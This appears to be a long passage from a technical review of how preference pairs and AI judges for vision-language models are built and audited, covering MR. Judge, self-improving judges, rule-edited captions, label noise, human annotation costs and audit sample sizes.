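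For each training question, the judge receives two to four candidate answers in random order, one of which is the reference. The number varies so that the judge doesn't overfit to any one number of options. The instructions rank harmlessness above accuracy and accuracy above detail, so an answer that counts objects correctly should rank above a more detailed one that miscounts them. A question with four candidates yields three usable preference pairs rather than six, because nobody has ranked the wrong answers against one another.

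### Explanations from a model that can't see

A judge could learn from these questions by reinforcement learning alone, but Pi and colleagues found that it then rarely went back to check its own reasoning. They wanted to show it longer explanations first. Multimodal models didn't write these reliably, so they used text-only models, in three steps that the preprint's appendix sets out:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-32B describes the image in detail.
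2. A text-only reasoning model, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, reads the description and the candidates and explains which is best. The description may leave out something important, so the prompt also gives the correct letter and tells the model to pretend not to know it.
3. Another language model deletes any mention of the hint and changes phrases such as "the description" to "the image".

The hint makes the explanation end with the right letter, but it can't supply evidence missing from the description. If the right answer is four chairs and the description mentions only three, the text model still has to argue for four, and the cleaned explanation will present the fourth chair as visible in the image. The judge could learn to claim it has seen things it hasn't.

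The finished judge can choose the right answer even when its explanation gets the picture wrong. In one explanation, it counted five footballers and missed a sixth hidden behind another player. It still chose correctly because the other answer mentioned water bottles that weren't there.

After learning to reproduce the explanations, the judge goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method described earlier. It writes five verdicts on each question, and each verdict earns

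reward = 0.9 × (1 if the choice is correct) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is correct)

A verdict that exceeds a length limit gets 0. Pi and colleagues added this rule because the judge had begun to repeat itself or run on without finishing.

Suppose the judge picks the answer with four chairs in three of its five verdicts, and all five have the right format. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives advantages of 0.82 for the correct verdicts and −1.22 for the others. If all five are correct, every advantage is 0, so at this stage the judge learns nothing from errors it always notices.

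### MR. Judge's results

The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench in per cent.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 37.2 | 48.2 | 51.9 | 47.5 |
| Trained on explanations only | 55.2 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 70.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 60.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 | 72.7 |
| MR. Judge-7B (both) | 68.7 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 75.5 |
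| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the constructed questions. Reinforcement learning on them raised accuracy by 25.2 points without hinted explanations, and the explanations added another 2.8.

The gains are very uneven. MR. Judge-7B is far ahead of GPT-4o on general and hallucination pairs but 9.1 points behind on reasoning, where training added less than ten points. Ten votes per pair raised its reasoning score to 65.2%, still below GPT-4o's. A 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to solve some of these problems. The gains may also differ because the wrong answers in reasoning pairs are mistakes that strong models made on their own, while some hallucination pairs contain planted errors like those in the training data.

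Pi and colleagues report two figures inconsistently, and the published version of November 2025 repeats both inconsistencies from the preprint. They describe their dataset, MR-Judge-8K, as about 3,000 examples with explanations and 5,000 questions for reinforcement learning, but elsewhere they count 31,703 and 52,080, about ten times as many. The larger count fits better with 100,000 starting questions, but a builder who wants to copy the method can't be sure how much data it takes. They also claim a lead of 9.9% over GPT-4o, while their own table gives 75.5 − 65.8 = 9.7 points, a difference too small to matter.

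Using MR. Judge to choose the best of four answers to each MM-Vet question also raised six models' scores by 3.8 to 7.7 points. The comparison includes no other judge, so it doesn't show how much the constructed data contributed. The figures for two versions of LLaVA-OneVision also look suspicious. One has 14 times as many parameters as the other, yet their scores are nearly the same, at 50.6 and 50.8 before selection and 54.5 and 54.6 after it.

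The long explanations make the judge slower. On one processor, it took 1,078 seconds to judge 1,250 pairs, about 80% longer than the untrained model's 602 seconds.

### A judge that makes its own training data

MR. Judge needed reference answers and help from larger models. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a judge without either. Llama-3.2-11B, an open model from Meta, wrote the answers, added the errors and produced the explanations for its own training.

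For open questions, such as requests for a description, the model writes two responses and changes one or two details in one of them while keeping its length and style. The unaltered response counts as better. For short-answer questions, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common one counts as better, and a different answer picked at random counts as worse.

The model then judged every pair in both orders and explained its choices. Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs on which it made the expected choice both times, and trained it on its explanations for those pairs. They used the improved model as the judge in the next round. The share of the data that passed this filter rose from 19% at first to 43% by the fourth round.

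The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a larger model from the same family for comparison.

| Category | Before training | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: general | 29.7 | 45.3 | 42.5 | 50.3 | 42.6 |
| VL-RewardBench: hallucination | 30.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 51.4 | 57.3 |
| VL-RewardBench: reasoning | 54.9 | 58.0 | 61.2 | 59.6 | 61.7 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general | 59.0 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 64.2 |
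| Multimodal RewardBench: knowledge | 50.6 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 61.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: reasoning | 51.7 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 54.7 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: safety | 31.7 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 51.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: short questions | 56.5 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 68.9 | 77.1 |

On VL-RewardBench, the small judge's macro average rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, although the abstract gives the final figure as 0.51. This puts it level with Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on the hard general and hallucination pairs it reached only about 50%. It lost most of its tendency to choose the wrong answer on these pairs, but its accuracy is still close to chance.

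On Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy improved much only on short questions. Accuracy on general pairs didn't change overall, because correctness rose from 54% to 64% on pairs from VisIT-Bench but fell from 58% to 52% on pairs from NoCaps. Lin and colleagues suggest that it fell on NoCaps because those images show a wider variety of objects than their training images. Accuracy on safety pairs stayed well below chance, and none of the training pairs contained biased or harmful content. Dataset builders can expect constructed pairs to teach a model to recognize the kinds of errors they contain, but not much else.

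More rounds aren't always better either. Accuracy on the 749 hallucination pairs fell by ten points in the third round, too large a drop to be chance, and then recovered. The researchers stopped when benchmark scores levelled off, so they still relied on labelled pairs to choose the final judge.

The main attraction is the low cost. The whole project took about 400 hours of processor time. Lin and colleagues estimate that equivalent labels would cost $500,000 to $1 million from humans and $5,000 to $10,000 from GPT-4.

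### Editing captions by rule

Simple text rules can introduce errors without a model. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues used such rules to damage human-written captions for 70,000 web images. In one version of the data, half of the pairs change a single colour, number, size or position word, so "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other rules change every such word, shuffle and drop sentences, attach the end of another image's caption, or substitute that caption entirely. One ordinary processor core produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

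These pairs trained the very small judges described earlier, which read the internal state of an unchanged Qwen3-VL model. At one of its layers, the model holds a list of numbers, h, for each of the response's T tokens (words or parts of words). The judge averages these lists and multiplies the result by a single set of weights, w:

score = w · (1/T) Σ h

With the 2-billion-parameter model, that means training 2,048 weights. Each training step compares each of eight original captions with each of eight damaged ones and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to all 64 comparisons.

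The researchers used no human preference labels to train the weights, but they did use labelled benchmark pairs to choose the layer. The best layer was 4 to 12 layers below the top, depending on the model. For the 4-billion-parameter version, using it instead of the last layer raised the score by 5.8 points on the categories that the training could affect.

Rule-based edits were surprisingly good training data for such a small judge. The judge scored 70.9% on VL-RewardBench when trained on 15,000 pairs made by swapping words in captions, compared with 66.0% when trained on 15,000 of RLAIF-V's pairs. The captions were more than twice as long as RLAIF-V's responses, so the judge saw more text for the same number of pairs.

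On Multimodal RewardBench, the largest version, built on Qwen3-VL-32B, picked the correct one of two long responses in 72.6% of pairs, compared with 62.6% for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o at picking the response people preferred, scoring 63.6% against 69.0%. Training pairs that differ by a swapped word can teach a judge that accuracy matters, but they contain no information about whether people prefer a curt answer to a friendly one.

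The choice of edits also changes which tasks the judge does well on, which an overall score may not show. Li, Fan and colleagues sorted their pairs with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one judge on edits that clearly lowered CLIP's score and another on edits that barely affected it. The two judges scored about the same on the relevant categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench, the first judge did better on hallucination (78.4% against 72.0%), while the second did better on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

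### When the original is wrong

Reference answers contain mistakes too. Pi and colleagues reply that their method doesn't need perfect references, only wrong answers that are worse than the references, which they often are. If an image shows four chairs and the reference says "three", an edit to "two" leaves both answers wrong, but the label still favours the closer count. An edit to "four" corrects the mistake, but the label still favours "three".

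Li, Fan and colleagues work out what happens in a deliberately harsh version of this problem. Suppose a share η of the originals is correct, and every edit switches a response between correct and incorrect. The label then favours the correct version with probability η, so the wrong originals act like the random label errors described earlier. The judge learns to separate the scores of the correct and incorrect versions by

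difference = log( η / (1 − η) )

If 90% of the originals are correct, the judge learns to score the correct version 2.20 higher. If 60% are correct, it still learns to score the correct version higher, but only by 0.41. Real edits rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one, so fewer labels should be reversed than in this model.

The calculation supports Pi and colleagues as long as the mistakes in the references are scattered. If the reference writers missed half-hidden chairs 70% of the time, η is 0.3 for those photographs. If the edits supplied the true count, the judge would learn a difference of −0.85, in favour of the miscount. Hinted explanations would make this worse, because the text model would also write an argument for the wrong reference. Neither paper measures how many of its originals are wrong. A dataset builder can estimate this by having people check a sample, with extra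 cases from material where mistakes seem likely.

### When most answers agree on a mistake

Taking the most common answer as the better one assumes that a model is usually right when it is consistent. In a different experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B answer 500 hard questions about photographs 16 times each. The most common answer made up 85% of the 16 answers on average, yet it was wrong for about a third of the questions.

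Results were worse on questions about counting and position. On 241 such questions, the most common of the model's 16 answers was right only 48.5% of the time, while at least one of the 16 was right 80.9% of the time. For the 32.4% of questions that make up the difference, the model gave a right answer at least once but gave some wrong answer more often. A pair made from one of those questions could label the right answer as worse. The problem should be smaller on ordinary material, because another model had written these questions to be difficult, but requiring five matching answers out of 16 would miss many of these cases.

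Filtering by the judge's own verdicts doesn't help much either. If Llama misses the half-hidden chair when it answers, it will probably also miss it when it judges, approve the label, and write an explanation that ends up in the training data.

Lin and colleagues also built a set of pairs using the known correct answers instead of the most common ones. Surprisingly, the judge trained on the most common answers did better, by 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's short questions. This was partly because more of its pairs passed the filter, which gave it more training data. When the researchers cut the larger set to match the smaller one, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

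They suspect that a correct choice often comes with a bad explanation. In one example, a response adds an extra zero to a long number in the image. The judge correctly prefers the other response, but praises its description of the font and never mentions the extra zero. This could happen with either kind of pair, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself. Pairs with known answers may also include more questions that the model can't really solve. When it chooses correctly by luck, little can be learned from its explanation.

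The experiment is good evidence that wrong majority answers did not ruin the training, at least on these tests. It doesn't show that they are harmless, because Lin and colleagues don't report how often the majority was wrong. Where correct answers are available, a builder could use them to discard the wrong majority answers.

### Errors that give themselves away

A judge may learn to recognise how a wrong answer was produced instead of what is wrong with it. Several wrong answers in MR. Judge's appendix make this easy. For a question about how many green cylinders remain, the reference is "The answer is 1", while the wrong answer is a long explanation that arrives at 2. A pie chart question has the same contrast. In a geometry problem, the wrong answer picks an option but includes the statement that "this is still not correct". A judge could get all three right without using the image, and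 the first two would teach it to prefer shorter answers.

Other examples are much better. In one, the error swaps the descriptions of two kinds of shoe wear in a long paragraph and changes almost nothing else.

The answers in MR. Judge's pairs also differ in authorship, because the better one always comes from an existing dataset and the wrong ones from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Li, Fan and colleagues tested an extreme version of this difference by training a judge to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. When it chose among 16 captions, it picked ones with more invented objects than a random choice would. It had learned to tell people from models, which is useless when models wrote both responses. MR. Judge must have learned more than this, because its accuracy on other models' answers rose by 28 points, but its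 training data may contain some of the same problem.

Having one model write both answers, as Lin and colleagues did, removes the difference in authorship but doesn't guarantee that the error will be subtle. In their example, a downtown skyline whose "glass facades reflect the afternoon sunlight" becomes a suburb whose "brick facades absorb the evening moonlight", which sounds odd even to someone who hasn't seen the picture.

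Training on very obvious pairs can make a judge worse. When Li, Fan and colleagues used only captions of other images as the wrong answers, their judge reached 99% accuracy in training but scored slightly below the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. Changing about 14 words of the same caption instead of one also made the training pairs nearly trivial, but it did less harm. Overall accuracy on both benchmarks barely changed, though accuracy on VL-RewardBench's general pairs fell from 63.0% to 54.7%.

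Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. The judges trained on edited captions ranked a caption above a copy with one added error at least 93% of the time, a task that doesn't require knowing how many errors the original contained. But when they had to choose the most accurate of 16 captions that a model had written normally, their choices were no better than the model's single most likely caption.

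Even the 93% is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen3-VL's own estimate of how likely each caption is did equally well with no training as a judge. That estimate also favoured the original caption 91% of the time when the edited caption was still true, so it was largely reacting to the change in wording. The 2-billion-parameter judge did not have this problem. It chose the original in 51.2% of those cases, close to an even split. The 8-billion-parameter judge chose the original in only 29.1%, so it favoured the edited wording for some reason unrelated to truth.

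A builder can run the same check by asking people or a model to rephrase some originals without changing their meaning. If the trained judge consistently picks either the originals or the rephrasings, it is responding to the edit itself. The audit's test without images is also useful for constructed pairs, because a high score means that many wrong answers can be spotted from the text alone.

### Using a model's natural mistakes

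Pairs can have known labels without planted errors. Li, Fan and colleagues built 3,462 pairs from answers that Qwen3-VL models had written normally. Each pair contains a right answer and a wrong answer to the same prompt. They used answer keys to check answers to maths and knowledge questions, and compared the objects mentioned in captions with a list of the objects in each photograph.

They tested the resulting judge on four sets of 16 captions per image. On average, the model's most likely caption included an invented object 37% of the time. The rate was slightly higher, at 40%, for captions chosen by the 8-billion-parameter judge trained on edited captions, and 32% for those chosen by the new judge. Perfect choices would have given 8%. On VL-RewardBench, however, the new judge scored 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the judge it replaced, so a builder who relied on the benchmark would have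 rejected the judge that was better at selecting captions.

The result is limited because the researchers used the same object lists to label the training pairs and to measure the outcome, so the judge may favour captions that mention fewer objects. The verified labels also made little difference when the researchers used such pairs to train the captioning model itself with DPO. The share of its captions with invented objects fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with verified labels and to 41.2% with pairs in random order.

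For a judge that has to choose among one particular model's answers, this is still the most promising way to build pairs. In the dining room example, the builder would have that model answer many times, then pair an answer that says "four" with one that says "three". Both answers would come from the same model and share its style, and the miscount would be an error the model really makes. However, someone would still have to check that there are four chairs to know which answer is right.

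## Deciding where to spend human labels

People have to check some of the labels, but they are too slow to check them all. Li and colleagues report that VL-RewardBench's checkers needed 65 seconds per sample. At that rate, labelling 100,000 pairs once takes about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. If three people label each pair so that a majority can decide, it takes about 5,400 hours.

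Many of those hours can go into pairs that turn out unusable. Only 932 of VL-RewardBench's 3,785 candidate pairs passed checking. If each candidate took 65 seconds, each usable pair required more than four minutes of work. The candidates were pairs that several models had misjudged, so ordinary datasets should lose a smaller share. But builders who send people only the pairs that are difficult for models should expect similar losses.

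Some human labels are still necessary to catch errors that models share and to test the finished judge. They are also needed to learn which style of answer people prefer, because no answer key records that.

### What 120,000 human-labelled pairs took

Most human-labelled multimodal datasets are small. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists 1,400 examples for RLHF-V, 10,000 for LLaVA-RLHF and 16,000 for M-HalDetect, all about hallucination. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the exception, with 120,000 pairs built from 30,000 questions about images, videos and safety.

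They started with more than 10 million questions, so they first had to choose which ones people would label. They grouped the images into 100 clusters by similarity and sampled from every cluster. They also raised the share of image questions that need long answers from 12% to 40%.

Three or four strong models answered each question. More than 50 annotators, supported by eight experts, then spent two months scoring each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranking the responses, and writing down their reasons. The experts checked the work periodically, and annotators redid low-quality samples. Annotators also wrote a correct response when all the responses were poor, and added errors to make a worse one when all were good.

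An image question with long answers took more than eight minutes to label on average. Four responses make six pairs, so this is about 80 seconds a pair, close to the VL-RewardBench figure. But the six pairs share responses, so they contain less information than six separate pairs.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the dataset to critique each response and then score it. The annotators' reasons were short, so GPT-4o expanded them into fuller critiques for training. The table shows results on 170 pairs from the same dataset.

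| Judge | Correct pairs | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 50% |
| Trained on the labels alone | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on labels and the annotators' reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Trained on labels and expanded reasons | 85% | 67% |
| Same judge, given the annotators' reasons during the test | 93% | 87% |

The written reasons seem to have been worth collecting, since they helped the judge even though its preference labels stayed the same. But the 170 test pairs come from only about 50 questions, so a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

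The paper's claim that this judge rivals GPT-4o doesn't hold on VL-RewardBench, where the judge's reported average was 50.2% (its three category scores actually average 51.0%) and GPT-4o's was 62.4%. The judge did improve on the 36.5% of the model it started from, and the test disadvantages it because a version of that model helped to select the hard pairs. Still, MR. Judge-7B, which started from a newer model and trained on constructed pairs, averaged 71.1%. Two months of careful human labelling did not by itself produce a judge that did well on other material.

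Zhang, Yu and colleagues also argue that human labels are better than model labels for training the answering model. In their experiments, DPO on the human-labelled pairs worked much better than having LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight responses to each question and ranking them with a reward model. But the human-labelled responses came from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

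### How much people disagree

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On 100 VL-RewardBench samples, kappa averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 between pairs of annotators. If the two responses are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to 85% agreement. If the annotators' errors are also independent, each annotator is wrong on about 8% of response pairs.

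Under those assumptions, the majority vote of three annotators would be wrong on only about 2% of pairs. That accuracy justifies the extra labels in an audit or a test set, where a wrong label distorts every result. For training, the three labels are more useful on three different pairs. By the earlier formula for random errors, they are then equivalent to about 2.1 error-free labels, compared with only 0.9 if all three go to one pair.

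A majority vote corrects careless mistakes but does not settle differences of taste, and some questions depend much more on taste than others. *EmoPrefer* (Lian, Sun et al., 2025) asked three master's students to choose the better description of a person's emotions in a video. All three had passed a screening test, yet they agreed only 69% of the time without ties and 59% with ties.

Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the better model judges, scored 67.2 out of 100 on the resulting labels. The small gap between this score and the 69% that Lian and colleagues treat as an upper bound doesn't show that the model could replace an annotator. They say they kept only the videos on which all three annotators agreed, so a judge could in principle score 100 on that set.

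### What a single label hides

Even one careful person may find each response better in some way. In the dining room example, answer A is more accurate and answer B is more expressive. A single label records only the winner, so two annotators who see the same strengths and weaknesses can still give opposite labels.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected a separate label for each criterion. For open-ended questions, the criteria were completeness, use of visual detail, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning questions, they were use of visual detail, factual accuracy, logic, exploration of alternatives and conciseness.

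Nine doctoral students first labelled 20 practice examples individually and discussed their differences. Three of them then judged each real pair, one criterion at a time. Kappa averaged 0.718 on open-ended questions and 0.805 on reasoning, so people who knew which quality to judge agreed fairly well.

The work took 289 hours and produced 1,425 final labels for 425 prompts, or about 12 minutes a label. Much of that time went into repeated judgements and discarded material. If three people judged all 707 candidate pairs on all five criteria, each judgement averaged about 98 seconds.

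The table shows how often, in per cent, model judges matched the human labels. "All correct" means the judge matched the human labels on every criterion for a prompt.

| Judge | Open-ended: average | Open-ended: all correct | Reasoning: average | Reasoning: all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 32.8 | 80.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 31.4 | 69.8 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 29.8 | 77.4 | 45.2 |
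| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1 | 30.4 | 69.8 | 37.3 |
| R1-Reward | 55.8 | 17.7 | 54.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 | 9.4 | 55.3 | 16.7 |

The paper emphasises that even the best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, got every criterion right on only a third of the open-ended prompts. That figure is low mostly because a judge has to get several criteria right at once. The prompts have 3.3 criteria on average, and a judge with an independent 69.7% chance of being right on each would get them all right on about 30% of prompts. The average accuracies per criterion are more informative, and they are low partly because the researchers dropped pairs on which three strong judges agreed and mostly kept pairs with conflicting criteria.

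Models with similar averages can also differ on individual criteria, which matters when choosing an annotator. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are about equal on open-ended questions overall, but GPT-5 matched human labels for factual accuracy 75.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. For expressiveness, GPT-4o matched them 76.2% of the time and GPT-5 58.6%. Each criterion has only about 200 labels, so the gap in factual accuracy is close to what chance could produce, but the gap in expressiveness is not. A builder who wants to favor factually accurate responses, such as those with the correct chair count, would probably choose GPT-5 of the two.

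Training on overall preferences can make a judge treat all the criteria as one. On open-ended prompts where people preferred different responses on different criteria, Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected at least one of these conflicts 36.1% of the time. UnifiedReward, a judge built on that model, did so only 16.5% of the time. R1-Reward, built on the same model, improved to 45.6%, so such training doesn't always have this effect.

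Across nine of the criteria, the best commercial judge was also more accurate where people agreed more (a correlation of 0.73). The labels that models most often get wrong may therefore be ones that people find hard too, in which case a human label there would provide less certainty than one elsewhere.

### Custom criteria and ties

A fixed list of criteria can still miss what a particular user wants. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used criteria that annotators wrote themselves for each prompt. Three people labelled each pair by those criteria, with ties allowed. The benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, including video, audio and 3D objects. More than a third of the material was lost, 23% to invalid criteria and then another 15% to conflicting preferences.

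The best general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 76.7% when the test excluded ties and 66.5% when it included them. On questions about images, it scored 76.3% and 61.6%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 528 image questions, 98 of which were ties. A judge that never declared a tie but matched Claude's accuracy on the other pairs would score 62.1% on the full set, so Claude gained nothing overall from being allowed to declare ties. A builder who wants to exclude ties from a dataset can't assume that an annotator will find them just because the prompt allows that answer.

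Jin and colleagues' own judge scored 65.4% on the test with ties when its training data included written criteria, compared with 58.7% for a version trained only on general preferences. GPT-4o wrote those criteria and the matching labels, and three other models checked them, so teaching a judge to follow criteria doesn't necessarily take much human labour. People's time may be better spent deciding what the criteria should be.

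### How many pairs to audit

An audit based on a random sample of n pairs estimates an accuracy p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, when

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy near 80% and a margin of three points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683 pairs. The table shows the labeling time for other margins at 65 seconds a pair.

| Margin of error | Pairs needed | Hours for one annotator |
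|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 1.1 |
| 5 points | 246 | 4.4 |
| 3 points | 683 | 12.3 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 27.8 |

These sample sizes barely depend on the size of the dataset, so auditing a million pairs takes hardly more work than auditing 50,000. But each category needs its own sample. If only 40 of 683 random pairs are about counting, the margin of error for counting is about 12 points. Measuring six categories to within three points each takes 4,098 pairs, or 74 hours of labeling. Most builders can start with a margin of five points and label more pairs only in categories where the decision is close.

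### Dividing the work

Once the criteria are written down, the audit can decide which labels come from the model and which from people:

1. Sort the pairs into categories that might differ in difficulty, such as objects, counting, charts and long descriptions.
2. Draw a random sample from each category and have three people label it without seeing the model's verdicts. Let them declare a tie or reject a pair as unusable.
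3. Compare the model's labels with theirs, and calculate the accuracy and margin of error for each category.
4. Accept the model's labels in a category if even the lower end of the range is good enough and the wrong labels have no obvious feature in common.
5. In borderline categories, have people label the pairs on which the model contradicts itself when the order changes, or on which a model from another family disagrees with it.
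6. Have people label all the pairs in categories where the model does badly, or drop those categories.

Suppose a builder has 100,000 pairs, audits 400 in each of four categories, and requires the lower end of the range to be at least 85%. All the numbers in this example are invented except the annotation speed.

| Category | Pairs | Model's accuracy | 95% range | Pairs that people label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
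| Objects | 40,000 | 94% | 92–96% | None |
| Charts | 30,000 | 90% | 87–93% | None |
| Long descriptions | 20,000 | 84% | 80–88% | 5,000 disputed pairs |
| Counting | 10,000 | 65% | 60–70% | All 10,000 |

With three labels for each audited pair and one for each of the others, people supply 19,800 labels. That takes about 360 hours, a fifth of the time needed to label every pair once.

The saving depends on whether the model's errors are concentrated in the disputed pairs. Suppose the audit shows that the model is wrong on 40% of the disputed descriptions and 8% of the rest. If people relabel the disputed descriptions with an 8% error rate, the number of wrong labels among all descriptions falls from 3,200 to 1,600. Across the whole dataset, it falls from 12,100 to 7,800, about as many as if one person had labelled every pair. In practice, people will probably make more mistakes on disputed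 pairs than on ordinary ones.

The two sets of errors aren't equivalent, though, because 6,600 of the 7,800 wrong labels come from the model and may share a cause. If people review only the labels on which the two models disagree, they will miss errors that both models make. A builder should therefore also keep sampling accepted labels, particularly after changing the annotator or the models that write the responses.

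Research on text-only models supports dividing labelling between people and models. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends each pair to either a person or a model. The system uses 10,000 pairs with both kinds of label to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on any given mix, then chooses the mix with the best predicted performance. Miranda and colleagues report that the chosen mixes trained better reward models than either source alone. Prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests were among those that could benefit from human labels. With images, the difficult categories would probably also include partly hidden objects, such as chairs, so anyone building a multimodal dataset would need to identify those categories again.

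### Showing people the model's answer

Asking people to correct a model's label can save time, but seeing the label may draw them towards the model's answer, an effect known as anchoring. VL-RewardBench's reasoning labels, which GPT-4o drafted, were open to anchoring mainly when both responses were correct, because the known solutions then couldn't settle which was better. In Chen and colleagues' study, people accepted GPT-4V's and Gemini's scores at similar rates, which is also consistent with anchoring but doesn't establish it.

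A builder can measure how much wrong draft labels mislead annotators by attaching them to pairs whose correct labels are well established, then showing the pairs with the drafts to one group of annotators and without them to another. If people are wrong on 8% of the pairs without drafts and 20% with them, the drafts cause the extra 12 percentage points. With 200 pairs in each group, a difference of that size is clearly larger than chance would explain.

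If the effect is large, people should record their own label before they see the model's. They can still read the model's reasons afterwards, which may help them notice a chair they missed, and the dataset can include both their first and final answers.

### Correcting a total without correcting the labels

Even without relabelling anything, an audit can improve estimates about the dataset as a whole. Suppose a builder wants to know how many of 50,000 responses contain a factual error, and a model has flagged 24% of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a raw share like this is generally biased, because the model misses some errors and raises some false alarms. If people have checked a sample, the builder can estimate both rates and calculate

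true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the model flags 80% of wrong responses and 10% of correct ones, the true share of wrong responses is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, or about 10,000 responses. The formula doesn't identify which responses those are. The model has flagged 12,000 responses, 4,000 of which are correct, and has missed 2,000 that are wrong. A reward model trained on those flags would still learn from 6,000 incorrect labels.

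The corrected total also depends on how accurately the two rates were measured. If people checked 100 wrong responses, the detection rate has a margin of about eight points, and that alone means the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 23%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this uncertainty by estimating the true share and both rates together, while keeping the rates within a range that the human labels support. This method adds a little bias but gives more stable results. In tests on language model evaluations, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all the data as one group. Estimating separate rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

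The annotator's error rates may differ between the models it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same rates for different models needs justification, and that even a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied. Suppose the annotator and another model both make errors in 20% of their responses. The annotator detects 80% of the other model's errors but only 60% of its own, and has a false alarm rate of 10% for both. It will flag 24% of the other model's responses and 20% of its own. Correcting both figures with the 80% detection rate gives estimated error rates of 20% and 14%, so the annotator's own responses appear more accurate when they aren't. Measuring the detection rate separately for each model removes this false lead but requires a second human-labelled sample.
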